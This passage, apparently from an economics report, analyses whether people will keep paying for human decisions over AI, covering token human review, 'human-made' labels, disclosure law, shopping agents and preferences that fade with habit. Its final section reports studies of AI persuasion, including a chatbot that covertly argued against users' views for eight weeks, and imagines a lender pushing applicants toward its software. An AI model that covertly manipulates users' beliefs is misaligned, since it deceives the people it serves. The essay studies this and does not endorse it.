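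Even qualified reviewers can miss obvious mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some teachers believed a colleague had graded it, and others believed an AI had. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. When the grade was too generous, both groups corrected it about equally often. When it was too harsh, teachers corrected the AI less often than the colleague, which widened the study's measure of unfair grading by 22 percent. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

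Other reviewers do intervene. In a trial described in the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, teaching assistants corrected 12 percent of an AI's judgements about student essays, and students revised their essays better than with human feedback alone. The correction rate doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the assistants missed. They may have caught every error if the AI was wrong 12 percent of the time, but they missed at least 60 percent of its errors if it was wrong 30 percent of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits.

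It is uncertain how well these results apply to ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most writing on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and the teachers' experiment used such a task.

The economic pressure towards empty review seems clearer. *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports early results from a British trial, which suggest that AI marking may not save academics any time in the long run if they stay in charge of it. If the law partner reads each opinion properly, the firm loses much of what it saved by automating. A rival whose partner only signs them can charge less, and clients can't see the difference. Proper review wouldn't necessarily give clients better opinions either. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in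 which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

The software may also select what the reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the law firm's software sends the partner only the opinions it rates as doubtful, she can study those carefully and still never see the mistakes in the others.

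### When a false label pays

Economists call a quality that buyers can't verify even after use a credence attribute. For example, a car owner may never know whether her car needed the part that a mechanic replaced. Human origin is often a credence attribute too, as when customers who had played computer games couldn't tell which ones had human designers. Another mechanic might discover that a repair was unnecessary, but someone can reread a novel for years without finding out whether a human wrote it.

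Suppose a seller has a machine-made product and is thinking of labelling it human-made. She sells *n* copies, and the label lets her charge *m* more for each. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches her and *F* the total penalty if they do, including fines, damages and lost future sales. If she cares only about money, the false label pays when

*nm* > *qF*

An author who sells 5,000 copies for $2 extra each gains $10,000. If the penalty is $200,000, lying pays when the chance of getting caught is below 5 percent. If she sells 50,000 copies, lying pays when that chance is below 50 percent. A fixed penalty therefore deters big sellers less, although they probably attract more scrutiny.

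If a seller who has been honest secretly replaces her staff with machines, she keeps the premium she already earned and saves their wages. Her gain per copy is the cost saving rather than *m*, so it grows as machines get cheaper, even if the premium buyers pay stays the same.

False labels also hurt honest sellers. Suppose readers would pay $2 extra for a book if they were sure a person wrote it, but they think 40 percent of "human-written" labels are false. They might then pay only $1.20 extra. If writing without AI costs an honest author $1.50 more per copy, she loses money and gives up, which raises the share of false labels and lowers the premium further. The market for human-written books could collapse even if readers still wanted them just as much.

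### What human-made labels check

BBC News found at least eight schemes offering labels such as "Proudly Human", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* reports that some let creators download a badge with little or no checking, while others charge for an audit. In *How can I get a HUMN-1 certification for my website or blog?*, Winston AI promises an audit that takes only a few minutes.

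The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, relies on penalties to enforce its "Human Authored" mark. It opened the mark to all US authors in March 2026, with a normal limit of ten titles a year, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Authors must prove their identity and sign a legal agreement that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text, according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. The Guild doesn't check the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for such text.

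The Guild is counting on a large *F* to make up for a small *q* in the inequality. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, mentions liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars in a reply published in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, by the publishing commentator Jane Friedman, but she also says any lawsuit would cost at least six figures. Non-members pay $10 per title, so a single $100,000 case would use up the fees from 10,000 books.

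Other schemes try to raise *q*. Books By People, which certifies books for publishers, reviews the manuscript's history, features of the text and an account of how the author created the book. One of its founders told Publishers Weekly (2025) that it had rejected automated detection software because it was too easy to fool. Verify My Writing uses such software and issues a seal for a "human score" of 95 or more, according to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*. The same article describes Authortegrity, whose developers wanted cheating to take more effort than the certificate was worth. They planned to count a book as human-authored if a person had created at least half of it. The scheme was on hold by January 2026.

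Friedman knows of no studies showing that certification raises a book's market value. So *m* may currently be close to zero, which would leave little reason to cheat but also little reason to certify.

These schemes cover few of the decisions behind a product. The Guild's mark covers only the text of a book. The publisher could let software choose which manuscripts to buy, how many copies to print and which authors to advertise, and the mark would still be accurate. Readers who bought only certified books could then be supporting human writers while software decided which of them got published.

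### What food labels have achieved

Food labels show that certification can also cover a business's suppliers. People and Planet First, which verifies social enterprises, notes that independent certification became popular in the late 1980s and 1990s as a way to check claims across long distances and complex supply chains. Organic milk, for example, must come from cows that eat organic feed, so the standard also applies to the farms that grow it. The minority of shoppers who buy organic food have supported this system for decades. A label for human decisions could likewise require certified businesses to buy only from each other.

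A human-made label would need enough buyers to persuade suppliers to join. The Agricultural Justice Project's *AJP Policy Manual* (2012), which sets rules for a fair-labour food label, didn't require certain companies in the supply chain to get certified because the project thought it lacked the leverage. A wholesaler that sells 1 percent of its vegetables to restaurants with human-made labels would probably rather lose those customers than reorganise its purchasing.

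Certification doesn't stop all fraud either. In 2019 an American court sentenced Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, to ten years in prison for a years-long scheme to pass off ordinary grain as organic. Inspectors of organic farms can at least test crops for pesticides, but no test of a dinner can reveal whether a person or software chose the supplier.

### What the law makes sellers disclose

The European Union's main disclosure rules for AI, in Article 50 of its AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies with AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the content those systems generate. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

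In the restaurant, these rules would apply mostly to what diners see and hear. A chatbot that takes bookings has to identify itself as AI unless this is obvious. An AI-generated picture on the menu needs a mark that software can read. But guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exempt messages sent only between machines, and in a production workflow only the final output needs marking. Article 50 therefore doesn't require anyone to tell diners about software that plans the waiters' shifts or negotiates with the wholesaler's software. The marking rule is meant to help people recognise synthetic content, not to find out who made a decision.

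Publishers must visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Commission requires a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, so checking the spelling doesn't count. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) adds that the exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off. Readers can't see whether the review was genuine, so a publisher's incentive to do it properly depends on the chance of an investigation.

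Sellers take less risk by not mentioning AI than by lying about its use. EU consumer law prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, which could include a false claim that a person wrote a book. But most novels aren't about matters of public interest in the Commission's sense, so they don't need a visible label. In the United States, Rasenberger says, Congress hasn't required labels, and Amazon asks for disclosure of AI content but doesn't show the answers to customers. Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?*, a repost of an article in The Verge, mentions a romance author who earned a six-figure sum after producing more than 200 AI-generated novels in a year, none of them labeled as AI-generated.

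### When software does the shopping

Buyers themselves may also stop looking at products. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI agents that recommend or buy things on people's behalf. People can't tell an agent everything they want, so its choices will sometimes differ from theirs. If these mistakes are random and independent, they cancel out in a large market and prices still reflect what people want, but they don't cancel out if all the agents make the same mistake.

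A diner who prefers human cooks may not mention this when she asks her agent for a good dinner under $120, because she never had to say it when she chose restaurants by looking through the window. If every agent then picks the best-rated food for the price, restaurants with human cooks lose bookings just as they would if diners had stopped caring who cooks.

Suppose 30 percent of diners still insist on people in the dining room. Half of them remember to tell their agents, the agents honour 80 percent of those requests, and 90 percent of the labels they rely on are true. If everyone else gets machines, the share of diners who get human service is

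0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.108

or about 11 percent. Their preference then protects about 2 percent of the value of all the dinners instead of 6 percent, although nobody's taste has changed.

More diligent agents might not solve this. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners for the people they represent. If enough characteristics matter, a person does better meeting just two people herself than letting her clone search an unlimited number, even if the clone represents her with only small errors. Choosing a restaurant is much simpler than choosing a partner, but an agent can easily overlook a wish for human cooks among preferences about price, location and food. Companies could also pay or manipulate agents to ignore it.

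But an agent could check things that no diner would bother to. Before suggesting a table, it might look up the certificates of the restaurant, its wholesaler and the mill.

### Making upstream control visible

Cheaper checking could therefore extend the premium to earlier stages of production. Rainforest Alliance, which certifies farm products, expects AI to lower the cost of verification (*Trust in the Age of AI*). Suppose tracing every decision behind a dinner costs $8, using people at every stage adds $10, and the keenest 10 percent of diners would pay $12 extra for both. No restaurant would offer it, because the extra cost would be $18. If tracing fell to $1, the extra cost would be $11, so a restaurant could offer it, and preference might protect 14 percent of the value instead of 6 percent. But tracing can't help if diners don't care whether a person runs the mill, and there is hardly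 any evidence that they do.

Some of the necessary technology exists. Under the IPTC's *Media Provenance Policy*, news publishers can obtain cryptographic certificates that link content to a verified organisation. A similar certificate could show which manager approved a vegetable order, but not whether she had considered it before approving it.

Auditors would have to examine that separately. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the machine, how long they spend, and whether they have the authority to refuse. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, so auditors should read individual cases too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and auditing a sample of cases where they agreed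 with it. Auditors could also plant errors, as in the experiment with teachers, and count how many the reviewers catch.

Liability would give law firms a reason to cooperate. If a client could recover her fee and damages whenever a lawyer signed an opinion without reading it, the firm would have more to lose by allowing this. It would still need a reason to expect the client to find out, and audits would provide one.

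The United States Department of Agriculture already sends trained auditors to check production processes. According to the USDA, a company can even write the standard it is audited against. A restaurant group could similarly write a standard requiring that people choose the suppliers and can overrule the software, then ask a private auditor to check compliance. Auditing this at every supplier would take a lot of skilled work, so the hope of cheaper tracing depends on AI doing much of it. The Rainforest Alliance insists that a human remain accountable when AI shapes an audit. But if one auditor signs 60 AI-written reports a day, diners have as much reason to doubt the audit as clients have to doubt the law partner's opinions.

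## How preferences change with exposure and over generations

Real premiums may change as people use machines more, although the examples of the saver and the loan applicants have so far held them fixed. Someone who has dealt with lending software all her life may not understand why her grandmother paid extra for a loan officer.

At least four processes could reduce demand for human decisions, and they affect different parts of the delegation model. Learning how well the machine performs can correct an applicant's beliefs without changing θ. Habituation, the weakening of a reaction through repeated exposure, can lower θ itself. An applicant's first refusal by software may feel insulting and her fifth ordinary, even if she has learned nothing about its accuracy. Loss of skill or confidence raises D. If the saver leaves her investments to software for ten years, she may choose worse than she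 used to, or believe she would, and she then gives up more by taking back control. Finally, demand can fall without anyone changing their mind, as younger people replace older ones.

Generational replacement changes the average premium slowly. Suppose every current adult has a premium of $100, every new adult has one of $40, and new adults replace 2 percent of the population each year. After ten years, a fifth of adults are new, and the average premium has fallen only to $88.

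A falling average is compatible with all four processes. The table lists evidence that would help to separate them.

| Process | What changes | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Beliefs about quality | Showing people the machine's record has the same effect as years of use |
| Habituation | θ | People who use the machine want a human less, even though everybody knew both error rates from the start |
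| Loss of skill or confidence | D | People decide worse without the machine than they used to, and take decisions back after practising |
| Replacement of older people | Who is in the population | The average falls, but each person's answer stays the same |

To measure how exposure changes preferences, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, assign some of them at random to use the machine, and charge them for human decisions. Existing studies fall well short of this. Even changes within a single session can be hard to interpret. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people were more willing to delegate when their own trust in the AI was higher. But changes over the session could have come from learning, fatigue, habituation or growing familiarity.

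### Two decades of experiments

Recent experiments find less resistance to AI than older ones. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, which end in 2023, the average d was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. The average for judgements of AI's competence rose from −0.31 to 0.02, for feelings about it from −0.60 to −0.17, and for behavioural responses from −0.32 to −0.19, though the change in behaviour is small enough to be due to chance. If people had only learned that AI was competent, we might expect their feelings to change less than their judgements, so learning may not be the whole explanation.

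Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, describe a "small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI". The average d across 287 results from 136 studies, with more than 119,000 people, was −0.15. After accounting for features of the AI, the task, the participants and the study, they found that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year. At that pace, a reluctance of 0.15 would disappear in seven and a half years, but the trend may not stay linear. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

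Neither trend shows that individuals changed their minds, because each experiment involved different people and different machines. An early experiment might have used a statistical formula, and a recent one a chatbot. Li and colleagues tried to account for the differences between machines by recording whether people thought the AI was more capable than a human, but they could establish this for only 21 of the 287 results, so the measure would miss most gradual improvement in the machines.

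The average effect can also change because researchers study different tasks. Suppose d is always −0.4 for surgical robots and zero for film recommendations. If robots make up three quarters of the experiments in one decade and one quarter in the next, the average moves from −0.3 to −0.1 although nobody's attitude has changed. The trends are also weak evidence about differences between generations. Li and colleagues found no reliable link with age, but they compared the average ages of whole samples, which is a poor substitute for comparing older and younger people.

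Surveys that repeat the same questions avoid some of these problems, and they don't all show growing acceptance. Baumann and colleagues found that people in Switzerland accepted AI less after the generative AI boom than before.

### Drivers who answered twice

One of the longest recent survey series is about cars. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) describes annual surveys of roughly 2,000 Americans each, who were asked how much automation they would be most comfortable with in their own car if cost were no barrier. The scale ran from Level 0, where the car gives only warnings and momentary help, to Level 5, where it drives itself anywhere.

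The only significant trend was towards Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver stays in charge. Trust in Level 2 also rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5, where the car drives itself, fell. Many new cars have Level 2 features, so drivers may have grown used to the automation they could try. If so, using automation that assists them did not make them more willing to let a car drive itself.

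The survey also questioned 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. About half of those who had wanted Level 0 or 1 moved up, and 57 percent of those who had wanted Level 4 or 5 moved down. The published percentages imply that around 35 percent of all 316 came to prefer less automation and 23 percent came to prefer more. Careless answers could produce moves away from both ends of the scale, because someone who starts at the top can only move down, but they should produce about as many moves up as down. These drivers don't necessarily represent the country, but their answers are evidence that people can become less accepting of automation over time.

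Drivers over 60 tended to prefer Level 2, while younger drivers were keener on Levels 4 and 5. Neiss reports a similar age difference in an American survey from April 2026. If young people keep these views, acceptance of driverless cars will slowly rise as they replace older generations. But their views may change as they age. A 25-year-old who would happily sleep in a driverless car could feel differently when travelling with her children. The foundation found no significant trend within any age group.

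Comfort with fully automated trains rose over the same years, while comfort with driverless taxis, buses and private cars fell. Learning could explain both changes if people heard mostly good news about trains and bad news about taxis. The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes may have raised doubts.

### After the first ride

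A passenger in a driverless taxi is in a similar position to the loan applicant, since she chooses only whether a human or a machine drives. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Of those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40 percent would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who hadn't.

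But people choose whether to ride. About seven Americans in 100 were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, and two of those seven had taken a ride. Bishop's figures would look the same if all seven had always felt that way and riding had changed nobody's mind.

Other data suggest that riding in a robotaxi does change some minds. According to AutoInformed, the research firm J.D. Power found in 2023 that 47 percent of riders gained trust during a ride and 2 percent lost it. The other 51 percent already had high trust and kept it, so comparing riders with everyone else exaggerates the effect of the ride. J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* reports that in 2024, 77 percent of riders would prefer a robotaxi to a ride with a human driver at the same price. Most riders therefore would not pay extra for a human driver, though some may not have been willing to before their first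 ride either.

It is less clear whether people get used to driverless cars just by living among them. In 2024, J.D. Power found that 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding in a fully automated car, compared with 20 percent of non-riders overall. However, companies may have launched first in cities where people already liked the technology. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, remained sceptical about safety and only 5 percent had recently used a robotaxi.

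Longer experience can also reduce trust. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students more often reported increased trust after first using a coding assistant and decreased trust after extended use. This could be sensible learning if the assistant's mistakes took time to notice. But *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people's sense of gaining agency from conversational AI affects their further use more than its errors do. Someone who values control may therefore use AI more because it makes her feel in control, whether or not she still makes the decisions.

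### A premium that wears off

A small addition to the delegation model shows why habituation could matter so much. Let *a* be the share of decisions that machines already make, so *a* = 1 − H, and suppose the premium decays in proportion to it:

dθ/d*t* = −λ*a*θ

Here λ is the yearly rate at which the premium decays when machines make every decision. In that case, the premium after *t* years is θ = θ₀e^(−λ*t*), where θ₀ is the original premium, and it halves every (ln 2)/λ years. Nobody has measured λ, but if we assume it is 10 percent, the premium halves in 6.9 years when machines make every decision, and in 13.9 years when they make half of the decisions and their share stays constant.

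Suppose applicants' premiums are spread evenly between zero and $200, and D stays at $100. With fixed premiums, half the applicants would choose the officer forever. The table shows what happens if all premiums instead decay with λ at 10 percent.

| Year | Highest premium | H with fixed premiums | H with decaying premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | $160 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 8 | $120 | 50% | 17% |
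| 10 | $100 | 50% | 0% |

The officers lose all their customers in ten years, although the software gets neither cheaper nor better. Each applicant who switches adds to everyone's exposure, so premiums fall faster over time, from 5 percent a year at the start to nearly 10 percent a year at the end.

This depends on people getting used to automation by seeing others use it, as J.D. Power's comparison of cities weakly suggests. If people got used to it only by using it themselves, applicants who stayed with the officer would keep their premiums, and H would remain at 50 percent. Habituation would then make applicants who had left harder to win back, but it wouldn't drive away the rest.

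Decay can also make a temporary cost advantage cause a permanent switch to software. Suppose every applicant in a town has a premium of $100 and D is $60. Everyone uses officers, so there is no exposure and the premium doesn't decay. Then a software company subsidises its product, which raises D to $120, and everyone switches. When the subsidy ends, D returns to $60. If the subsidy lasted five years, the premium has fallen to $61, and all the applicants go back to the officers. If it lasted seven years, the premium has fallen to $50, and nobody goes back. The switch becomes permanent if the subsidy lasts longer than ln(100/60)/0.10, or about 5.1 years. Loss of skill would shorten that time, because officers who had spent years in other jobs would make more mistakes, and D would no longer fall all the way back to $60.

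Stable survey results don't yet rule this model out. If 5 percent of decisions are automated and λ is 10 percent, premiums fall by only half a percent a year. Attitudes could look stable for a decade and then change quickly once machines are common.

### Incidents, scarcity and norms

The model so far allows premiums only to fall, and several forces could push them back up. A simple way to include these is a recovery rate *r*, which pulls the premium back towards its original level:

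dθ/d*t* = −λ*a*θ + *r*(θ₀ − θ)

When machines make every decision, the premium now settles at θ₀*r*/(*r* + λ) instead of falling to zero. In the town with the subsidy, a recovery rate of 10 percent would leave the premium at $50, so a long enough subsidy would still make the switch to machines permanent. A recovery rate of 20 percent would keep it at $67 or more, and everyone would return to the officers when the subsidy ended. The threshold between these two outcomes is a recovery rate of 15 percent. Whether the loss of human control is permanent can therefore depend on how large *r* is relative to λ, and *r* is as uncertain as λ.

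Accidents provide the clearest evidence that aversion can rise. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That May, Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that 73 percent of American drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63 percent. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that about six in ten were still afraid in 2025, so fear seems to have fallen back close to its level before the accident. Trust hasn't risen steadily either. Kelley Blue Book reports that the share of people who would trust a self-driving car was 15 percent in 2022, 9 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in 2025.

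A short backlash could still have lasting effects, because feedback works in both directions. Suppose the premium in the subsidised town has fallen to $50 when a scandal over wrongful refusals raises it to $80. If D is $60, everyone returns to the officers, which ends exposure and stops the premium from falling. But if having to train new officers has raised D to $90, nobody returns and the premium starts falling again. A backlash is therefore most effective while people can still provide the service.

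Some people might pay a higher premium for human work as it becomes rare. If a meeting with a human loan officer became as exclusive as the one-off prints in Imas's experiments, a few applicants might pay much more for it than anyone does now. Their demand could sustain a small private market while the average premium kept falling, but it would do little to keep courts or lending policy in human hands.

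Social norms may be more important for shared decisions. KPBS (2026) describes research that links Americans' willingness to accept driverless cars to their fears about job losses and inequality. People with these fears might become more opposed to automation as it spreads, even if the machines work perfectly. Exposure could therefore increase their premiums, which would make λ negative for them.

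Norms can also change direction. In three survey waves reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of people who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis went from 67 percent to 39 percent and then to 70 percent. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, so much of this change could be due to chance. Universities can still teach and enforce such a norm, whatever students would choose. They can also make students practise without AI. Such practice may not make anyone value human decisions more, but it would preserve skills and so keep D down.

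### Changing people's minds directly

AI might also talk people out of wanting humans to make decisions, as Kulveit fears. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued for British policy proposals in text conversations. Among participants who also took a follow-up survey, AI initially moved agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale and humans moved it by 7.3. Five to ten months after the conversations, the effects had shrunk to 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for humans, and the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

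AI also raised more money for charity than the canvassers. Its advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters.

Persuasion is much harder when the AI has to hide it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten of those assigned the covert chatbot never encountered the topic, but even those who did moved much less than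 people who had the open conversation. The covert persuasion also made people less willing to keep using the chatbot.

Neither study measured the preference for control. The closest evidence from either is a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their attitudes to social media improved by 0.17 standard deviations, and by 0.10 when measured again three weeks later. So a chatbot can make people think better of a technology, but liking social media is very different from wanting software to sentence criminals.

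If control premiums moved by as many standard deviations as opinions on basic income, one open conversation would lower the average premium from 16.7 to about 11 percent, and eight weeks of covert persuasion would lower it by half a percentage point. These estimates use the standard deviation from the Zurich experiment, 15.6 percentage points. A premium that people hold for moral reasons might move less.

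A lender would also have advantages that the chatbot in the covert experiment lacked. Basic income came up in only about 3 percent of the chatbot's conversations, whereas everyone who opens a lending app wants to discuss a loan. The lender could also argue openly for its own software just before each applicant chose who would judge her, and the effect would only have to last until she made that choice.
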